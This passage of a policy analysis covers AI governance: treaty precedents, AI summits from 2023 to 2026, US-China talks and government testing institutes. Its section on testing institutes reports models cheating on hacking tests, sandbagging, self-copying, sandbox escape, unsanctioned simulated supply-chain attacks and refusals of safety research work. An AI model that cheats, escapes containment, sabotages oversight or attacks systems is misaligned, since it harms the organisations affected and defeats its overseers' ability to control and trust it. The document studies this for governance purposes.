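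*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this success to a clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies and financial help for poorer countries. The consensus was less complete than that suggests. Official bodies were still publishing conflicting reports in the 1980s, and in March 1988, after governments had signed the treaty, the chairman of DuPont, a leading CFC maker, wrote that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. It is mildly encouraging for AI, where experts also disagree about the danger, that governments signed despite this disagreement.

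The substitutes probably mattered more. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, so they could comply with the treaty and stay in business. The treaty also barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that refused to join lost both suppliers and customers. Political scientists call a problem "benign" when the parties' interests largely coincide, and *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* notes that some of them describe ozone as a benign problem for the European Community.

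A similar trade rule could work for AI, because a few companies make the most advanced chips and their home governments could block sales to outsiders. A ready substitute for AI is harder to find. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points, rates it as having no close substitute in business or war. Weaker or more specialised AI would satisfy many customers, but not a company or an army that wants to be ahead of its rivals.

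The ozone layer can also recover despite some cheating, because the damage depends on total emissions and no single factory can destroy it. Members of the Montreal Protocol were still discussing illegal imports in 2022 and 2023, yet the layer is slowly recovering. An AI treaty cannot allow for any cheating if one developer is enough to cause a global catastrophe.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

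Nuclear weapons resemble AI more closely in what a state can gain by having them. Physicists realised soon after the discovery of fission in 1938 that a bomb was possible, and the United States used two in 1945. In 1946 the American government proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would take over all dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some warn that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American lead, and that a rival would see an AI treaty that locked in one country's advantage the same way. One work argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. By that argument,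 the United States and China will not sign much until each believes that its own AI projects, as well as the other's, could destroy it.

Five states had tested nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and nine are believed to have them today. Nobody knows how many states would have them without the treaty. The superpowers also pressed other states not to build the bomb, and building one is expensive, so the treaty was not the only reason nuclear weapons spread slowly.

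Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agency cannot punish anyone. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or use force. Its inspectors do not always find violations first. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, and the inspectors confirmed the breach afterwards. Sanctions and negotiations produced a deal in 2015 that limited the programme. The United States withdrew in 2018, after an election had changed its government, while the inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran then gradually stopped complying, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Enforcement has therefore depended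 on what a few powerful governments wanted at the time.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds similarities between advanced chips and nuclear material. Both are expensive, have civilian and military uses, and come from a concentrated supply chain, and inspectors can count them. But chips give off no radiation, which makes a hidden stock harder to find, and a trained model has no nuclear equivalent, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

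Governments also had less to fear from nuclear inspectors than they would from inspectors of datacentres. A nuclear plant is isolated from most of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector learns little about either. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they recognised that inspections would also reassure the Soviets that West Germany was not building a bomb. A single datacentre may process the work of banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies, and a government may decide that reassuring other countries isn't worth the risk of exposing that work.

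An even larger difference is that the treaty lets five states keep their weapons. Its designers could accept this because those states had strong reasons not to use them. An AI treaty on the same pattern would let the leading developers continue, although they are the most likely to build a catastrophic AI first. It could reduce the number of actors to monitor, but it would not end the acute risk period.

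### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also banned countries from developing or possessing biological weapons, but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined but secretly ran a programme that employed tens of thousands of people, which defectors began to expose in 1989. Members have considered adding verification since then, but Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected one proposed method because it might reveal companies' proprietary information.

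The Biological Weapons Convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, even though countries have little incentive to use biological weapons. They are unreliable and hard to control, most armies can achieve the same results with ordinary explosives, and using germs in war is widely considered shameful. Leading in AI, by contrast, brings prestige and profit. Since a superpower cheated even for a weapon of doubtful value, an AI treaty without verification has little chance of working.

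Training a frontier AI model is harder to hide than making biological weapons, because developers need large datacentres that use a lot of power, while a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant. Once trained, however, a model is like a germ in that it is easy to hide and copy. Inspectors might therefore supervise training much as they supervise nuclear plants, but they would have no comparable way to recall a model that someone had stolen or published.

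| | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| From alarm to controls | 1974 to 1989 | 1938 to 1968 | 1925 to 1972 for the ban; still no inspections |
| Coverage | Every UN member | Nearly every state, but not India, Israel or Pakistan | Most states, including the Soviet Union |
| Detection | Production reports and measurements of the air | Inspectors, who missed Iran's secret work | None of its own; defectors exposed the main breach |
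| Enforcement | Trade bans, plus aid for poorer members | Security Council sanctions, when its members agree | Consultation between governments |
| Speed | Limits came after visible damage, but in time for recovery | 23 years after the first use | Ban came after several states had built such weapons |
| Durability | Members have tightened it repeatedly | Still in force, with one disputed withdrawal | Still in force, though a major member broke it for years |

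### How much time AI allows

Governments took 15 years from the first warning to set binding limits on CFCs, and 30 years for nuclear weapons. Armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, but governments did not agree on a comprehensive ban with inspections until 1993. If we count from 2023, when many leading researchers and executives signed a statement comparing AI's risks to those of nuclear war, limits on AI would take effect in 2038 at the pace of the Montreal Protocol. Governments moved much faster once the ozone hole was discovered, freezing CFC production four years later.

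However, waiting for a shock is a dangerous plan for AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* observes that the nuclear and chemical treaties came after armies had used the weapons, so governments could learn from the results. Governments might learn in the same way from a smaller AI disaster, but nobody can count on one happening before a global catastrophe.

AI also changes faster than uranium enrichment did. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses a pause in which both countries stop advancing their AI but the stock of compute keeps growing. Each year, a country that cheats can then catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows a partial remedy from the nuclear regime by leaving inspection details out of the main text, so that officials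 could revise them without renegotiating the whole agreement.

Withdrawal is a related weakness. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared the exit terms of eight arms-control and environmental regimes, including all three in the table. None specifies conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most mainly cover early withdrawal by a member, and such clauses can be hard to enforce. The United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea has nuclear weapons. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier datacentre so far took about that long. This would be shorter than the notice in roughly seven out of ten international agreements, and it would leave the remaining members very little time to negotiate with the departing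 member.

### Whether the choice of cases decides the answer

Supporters of an AI treaty can cite the Montreal Protocol, and opponents can cite the Biological Weapons Convention. The cases differ in so many ways that three are too few to show which difference mattered. Hatz reports that historians of the nuclear age have the same worry, because they have only one such history to study and can't rerun it. Hatz still thinks comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useful, because people can use it to warn against designs that have failed and to make ambitious ones easier to discuss. Neither use requires the two technologies to be very similar, but neither produces a probability of success.

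Systematic scoring does not remove the problem, because somebody has to choose the scores. *The Tragedy of Productivity* grades several coordination problems on five conditions and combines the grades into an index of difficulty. AI scores 3,981 and nuclear rivalry 1,000. This fourfold gap comes from a net difference of three grade steps, each of which multiplies the index by about 1.6. The paper gives AI the worst possible grade for enforcement, partly because software is hard to observe, although it acknowledges that inspectors could partly observe large-scale compute. Improving that grade by one step would lower AI's score to about 2,500.

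Lists of precedents are biased because they usually leave out treaties that were never signed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. A fair sample would also include the talks on anti-satellite weapons, which failed three times between 1978 and 1989. They failed partly because relations between the superpowers worsened and partly because of the technology itself. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have settled such questions, but American officials feared that inspectors would learn other military and commercial secrets.

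Talks on long-range missiles ran into a similar obstacle in 1964. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space rockets, and it refused the inspections the United States wanted of both. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets looked different. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits that each could check with its own satellites. AI today is more like the rockets of 1964 than the later missiles, because the same chips and often the same models serve civilian and military users.

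## Summits and talks between governments since 2023

No treaty limits the development of frontier models. Since 2023, however, governments have held four global summits on AI, negotiated one binding convention, and created a scientific panel and a discussion forum at the United Nations. China is founding its own international AI organisation, and in 2026 Chinese and American leaders agreed to set up a way to warn each other about serious incidents. The texts and lists of signatories show how much governments have so far been willing to promise one another.

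### From "catastrophic harm" to "wide-scale adoption"

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one cause. They were acknowledging a danger that Critch and Yudkowsky had been debating on a web forum about a year and a half earlier.

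The signatories took on almost no duties. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", to support research and to meet again in 2024, but each country could still choose policies to suit its own circumstances. China did not take part in the second day's session on testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies as participants.

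The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", so safety now shared the agenda with the other two. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which describes the danger in more detail than any other summit has. They recognised that severe risks could come from models that help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They planned to define the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. China attended the ministers' meetings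 but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Companies also made safety pledges in Seoul, and governments promised to link their safety institutes.

The French government hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participants had to present company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the organisers confined discussion of a new international report on AI safety to a back room. He found the draft statement "bereft of firm commitments", with only a cursory allusion to the aims of Bletchley. The final statement set no risk thresholds.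 Its signatories pledged an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the statement in Paris. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says their reasons were very different. The British government wanted more clarity on global governance and more attention to national security. The American government reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral action and the references to diversity and inclusion. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that American officials had insisted beforehand that the statement leave out existential risk. If so, the United States helped to remove the kind of content that Britain found missing. Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates, "I am not here to talk about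 AI safety". Vance had taken office three weeks earlier, and the previous administration had signed at both Bletchley and Seoul.

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 drew 300,000 people, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes it as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The summit's declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), promotes "wide-scale adoption" of AI and access to it for every country. Its closest remark to the subject of Bletchley is that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The word "risk" appears more than fifteen times in the Bletchley declaration, but neither "risk" nor "safety" appears in the New Delhi declaration, which uses "voluntary" ten times.

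Almost any government could sign the New Delhi Declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations at its release, and the ministry's list has since grown to 92 (90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund). The list includes Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Iran, and the United States and China. The United States signed even though Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, had said the day before, "We totally reject global governance of AI". Signing was consistent with that position because the declaration does not set up any governance. The Brookings commentary suggests that the signature may reveal some American openness to voluntary cooperation.

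In Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), critics disagreed about the declaration's value. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dismissed it as "another round of generic voluntary promises" and took the American signature as a sign that the industry approved. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called it "not completely inconsequential" and wanted governments to build binding commitments on it.

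| Summit | Signatories | On catastrophic risk | What governments undertook | Who held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | To cooperate on research and meet again | Nobody who attended |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US | "Severe risks", including models that evade human oversight | To work on risk thresholds before Paris | China |
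| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and blocs, including China | A passing reference to earlier summits | No firm commitments | The US and the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund, including the US and China | Nothing | No concrete commitments | No leading AI power |

### A binding convention with wide exemptions

Governments have concluded one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. China did not help negotiate it. The parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

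The convention's exemptions matter more here than its duties. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the convention does not cover national defence. Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party may either apply the convention's obligations to private companies or take other measures to the same end.

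The convention mostly exempts AI systems during training and while only the company's own staff are using them, although a catastrophic AI could escape its makers' control at either stage. It would also exempt a military project to build the same system. A convention on human rights has good reasons to concentrate on systems already in use, since those are the ones that refuse people loans or misidentify them to the police.

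The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after it opened for signature, too few had ratified it. Parties have to report to one another on what they have done, and they settle disputes by negotiation, but nobody can impose a penalty. Given Poirier and Hoffman's finding on enforcement, there is little reason to expect the convention to restrain a government that doesn't already want to comply.

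### The United Nations and China's alternative

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states. A new 40-member scientific panel, co-chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report at the meeting.

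According to the panel's report, policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it. This dilemma applies to the whole diplomatic effort. The report estimates that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The dialogue meets again in May 2027, ten months after its first session. At that rate, agents will by then be able to handle tasks about three to six times as long as at the first session. The General Assembly has given the dialogue no mandate to meet after May 2027, and the panel's mandate runs for three years.

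Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work. That may help its findings survive in a body where Washington and Beijing disagree about most things, but it also leaves the next step to governments, which mostly have other priorities. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers collected before the session, governments were the only type of contributor to put building up countries' own AI capacity first. Most other types put safety first.

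Wider attendance helps to explain the New Delhi declaration. American pressure and industry lobbying may have played a part, but most governments have no frontier developer at home and fear missing out on the technology. When a summit on catastrophic risk admits sixty more countries, its agenda comes to reflect their priorities. Including them is fair, since the technology will affect everyone, but it makes the summit poorly suited to drafting limits for the few companies that might build something catastrophic.

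China has built its own institution around the desire for access. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with headquarters tentatively in Shanghai, and by July 2026 twenty-nine countries had signed the agreement to establish it. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion among policy specialists that month, in which speakers noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and said the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. The United States has meanwhile gathered 24 signatories in Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Neither group was set up to restrain its leading member, and several participants in the discussion worried that the two together would make governments think of AI as a contest between two blocs.

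### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

An agreement on frontier models would have to include the United States and China above all. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Their governments have issued several statements about AI, which are easy to overrate if one confuses what both sides put in writing with what one side's officials said on television.

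Officials from the United States and China held a formal meeting on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no joint document and offered each other no way to check compliance, but each government included the point in its own written account. Neither country gave up much by affirming this, since the United States had already adopted the policy in 2022 and it is hard to imagine what either would gain from letting software start a nuclear war.

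US President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the US and Chinese governments agreed to discuss AI safety protocols. The Greek newspaper To Vima interpreted even this agreement as a sign of fierce competition between them. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai published a more hopeful view, that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising".

The talks became more definite in September, when Xi came to Washington for a three-day summit. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit research group, noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders' meetings ended without a formal AI agreement. But the two governments then published matching statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both announce "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue to "exchange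 views on risks and benefits", with its next round due by the end of November.

The American statement announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but the Chinese one announces an "AI Dialogue". The White House had said that the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The name itself is unimportant, but the difference shows that one government can report an agreement that the other's text doesn't confirm.

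On 12 November, nearly seven weeks later, the two governments were still developing the channel and planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Five days later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The delay is not strong evidence against the channel, since Washington and Moscow took about ten weeks to get their nuclear hotline running after they agreed on it in 1963. But the United States and China have not published a definition of an AI incident, whereas a missile launch needed no definition.

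Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI and had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The guardrails remain unspecified. On the same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) drew the same contrast. The two positions are compatible if Trump objects only to multilateral rules and not to a deal with China, but nobody has tested this yet.

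The most specific claim about Shenzhen came a day later, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This is one official's account, and the scope of the promise is uncertain. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A drone could not choose a target by itself under the first wording, but it probably could under the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

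If both governments keep all these promises, human officers will approve nuclear launches and perhaps large attacks, and each government will know whom to call when a model misbehaves. Companies in both countries will still be free to train any model they like. The promises about weapons are worth making because they lower the risk of an accidental war, but a rogue AI could act without approval from the chain of command.

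The incident channel is more relevant. A few hours' warning that an AI has escaped could matter a great deal if the rest of the world can contain it, and the channel would then be a cheap part of the defences that Christiano had in mind. The warning would come too late if one unrestrained AI is enough to cause a global catastrophe. The channel also depends on the responsible party reporting its own embarrassing failure. Soviet officials did not admit to the Chernobyl accident until monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation, and a rogue AI would give off no similar signal.

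### Decline, or slow progress

These three years can be read as a decline. In 2023, governments described the danger, in 2024 they planned to measure it, and by 2026 they had stopped mentioning it at summits. After the Paris summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the summits might no longer play the role their founders intended, and the New Delhi summit supported that conclusion.

The list of signatories has grown, and it again includes the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. But both had already signed at Bletchley, under a text that spoke of catastrophe. All but two of the 28 Bletchley countries, Nigeria and Türkiye, also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with 64 that had not been at Bletchley. Few of those 64 could train a frontier model soon. Their support may help a future treaty, for instance by denying a developer fleeing its rules somewhere to move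 its datacentre, but it adds little to coverage now.

The evidence for slow progress is stronger outside the summits. After Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to return the series to its original purpose and called for a separate, narrower process for security risks. He thought the United States would accept this more readily because it would not burden the whole economy. He also expected the large powers to find common ground against criminals and other non-state actors, since a great power has far more computer systems to protect than a gang does. Nineteen months later, the same US administration that had sent Vance to Paris agreed with China that the two countries would warn each other about incidents, which is roughly the kind of step Ó hÉigeartaigh had recommended.

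The cases only partly support the idea that governments sign texts that commit them to nothing and refuse specific ones. Domestic politics and rivalry explain their decisions at least as much as the wording does. China stayed out of the Seoul ministers' statement, which was the most specific, but it had also been absent from the Bletchley session on testing, so it may have objected to a Western-led group and not to thresholds. The United States refused to sign in Paris after a change of president, and the text it refused was weaker than the ones it had signed.

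On coverage, the record is better in one respect than a sceptic in 2022 might have predicted, because the two governments with authority over most of the world's large AI computers are talking to each other about the danger. An agreement between them alone would cover about nine-tenths of the computing power that the UN panel counted. But so far neither has promised the other to limit any model or developer, and nothing described here prevents a signatory from building an AI of any size.

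The summits and talks have produced no means of enforcement. No summit declaration is binding, the Council of Europe's convention carries no penalties, and the American and Chinese governments have not said what either would do if the other ignored a warning. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. An agreed definition of an incident would be a modest result, but it would give each government, for the first time in these talks, grounds to accuse the other of failing to report one.

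## Government institutes that test AI models

An agreement to limit AI would need people who can examine a model and tell whether it is dangerous. Two governments began hiring such people before this was called for at any summit. In November 2023, according to Eastern Eye, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a British institute to test frontier models, and the United States announced its own the same month. These institutes now have three years of practice, but only on models that developers have released or shown them.

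### How a test works

Testing usually begins with a voluntary agreement that lets the institute's staff use a developer's model, often before its public release. The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers can then measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards, and test separately how hard they are to bypass. Testers don't need an agreement to examine open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

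Some tests measure a model's skill at tasks such as breaking into a simulated company network. In others, staff try to talk the model into helping with a crime. A growing number check whether a model does things unprompted, such as sabotaging its work or copying itself to another computer.

A recent American test, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), consists of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The institute chose the subject and developed the questions with the company Scale AI, which tested about 30 frontier models on them. Most models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous, and they were just as likely to answer when the risk outweighed the benefit as when it didn't. Scale keeps the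 questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

A model with a low test score may still be dangerous. The British institute, usually called UK AISI, has found that models can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a test with a tight limit on computing power underestimates what they can do. In July 2026, it reported that models had cheated in every one of its tests of hacking ability.

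After a bad result, the institute can tell the developer and the rest of the government, and it can publish what it found. The developer then decides whether to fix the model, delay it or release it as it is. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the benefits of its agreements. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and has got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. These findings did not give it the right to keep a model off the market.

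### The British and American institutes compared

UK AISI says it receives £66 million a year, has more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. The US government has legal authority over most of the leading developers, but its institute receives $10 million, about an eighth as much, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The American institute has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is standing in.

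| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | "Tiny", according to ABC News; no permanent director |
| Testing record | Tests since November 2023; at least a dozen models named in public | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models |
| Developers with agreements | Include Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI |
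| Power to demand a model, block its release or fine its developer | None among its stated functions | None among its stated functions |

The testing records aren't directly comparable, because one model can undergo several evaluations and some of the work never becomes public.

### How "safety" disappeared from the names

The two institutes worked closely together at first. The British institute had begun testing models before their release by February 2024, and in April the two agreed to run joint tests and share their findings. The American institute announced its first access agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. By the end of the year, the institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In November 2024, governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to link their institutes,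 as they had promised in Seoul, but China was not a founding member.

In 2025, the British institute, the American institute and the international network all dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February, days after the Paris summit. In June, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the American institute would become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation", or CAISI. By December, according to UK AISI's review of the year, the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

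The network still meets, most recently in Seoul in July 2026, and publishes lists of good testing practices. This is useful groundwork for a treaty because governments are more likely to accept each other's test results if they use the same methods.

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and renegotiated its two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. By October, its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the whole federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the latest name change probably doesn't reflect a decision about testing.

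### Whether the work changed as well

The British institute has published more about loss of control since it put "security" in its name in February 2025, so the change did not mean dropping the subject. Its website lists 25 items from the year before the change, and only one of them, a plan for studying how developers could argue that a system is safe, mentions loss of control in its title or summary. By a rough count, about a quarter of the 70 or so items since then concern AI systems that escape, cheat or resist their overseers, or ways to prevent this. They include tests of whether models can copy themselves, break out of sealed test environments, or deliberately do badly in a test. The shift probably has more to do with models becoming much better at acting alone than with the new name.

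The results have also become more worrying. In April 2026, the institute's researchers published a study of whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. They confirmed no instance of sabotage, although two of the models often refused to do the work, according to a summary by Nexairi Mentis. In September, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that the victim relies on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two tests measured different behaviour, so they don't show a trend by themselves, but a reassuring result for one generation of models is clearly weak evidence about the next.

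In the United States, the institute's priorities changed along with its name. Its mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Staff are also to look for hidden back doors in foreign models and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The statement does not mention loss of control. The assessments the institute has published in 2026 cover Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It has still done some work on loss of control. It has written about cheating by AI agents, and NIST lists a CAISSI guide to handling incidents during training and testing.

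In June 2026, officials told the American institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order on early access to models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd raised the matter with the White House in a letter at the end of that month (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In October, the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that the institute might now soften its findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more money.

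### A joint test of a Chinese model

Despite the pause, UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 a week earlier and planned to make its weights public by 27 July.

In one test, Kimi K3 had to write a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

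The other test was an attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models succeeded in six and seven. A real company would be harder to attack, since the simulated network had nobody defending it and was deliberately built with a way in.

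Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, so the scores compare what the models can do, not how they respond to ordinary users. Neither institute reported any change by Moonshot, even in their August update to the assessment. Once the weights are public, a later fix would not reach copies people have already downloaded.

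Developers who cooperate with the institutes have been quicker to act. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them from the American institute. But such fixes cost a company little and protect its own customers. Nobody yet knows whether a developer would give up a profitable model because a government tester advised it to.

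### What voluntary access can detect

If one rogue AI is enough to cause a global catastrophe, voluntary testing falls far short of the detection requirement. A developer with something to hide can decline to take part, or submit one model while training another. Testers normally receive a model after training, when the developer's own staff may already be using it. Neither institute has announced an agreement with a Chinese developer, so their testing of Chinese models mostly depends on what the companies choose to release.

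The institutes are much more useful if the rest of the world can contain or survive a rogue AI. In 2026, UK AISI found that the latest open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Testing a new closed model therefore gives banks, hospitals and software makers several months' notice of the hacking abilities that anyone will soon be able to download, but only if they are told the results, and the American pause on publication means that some of that notice is lost.

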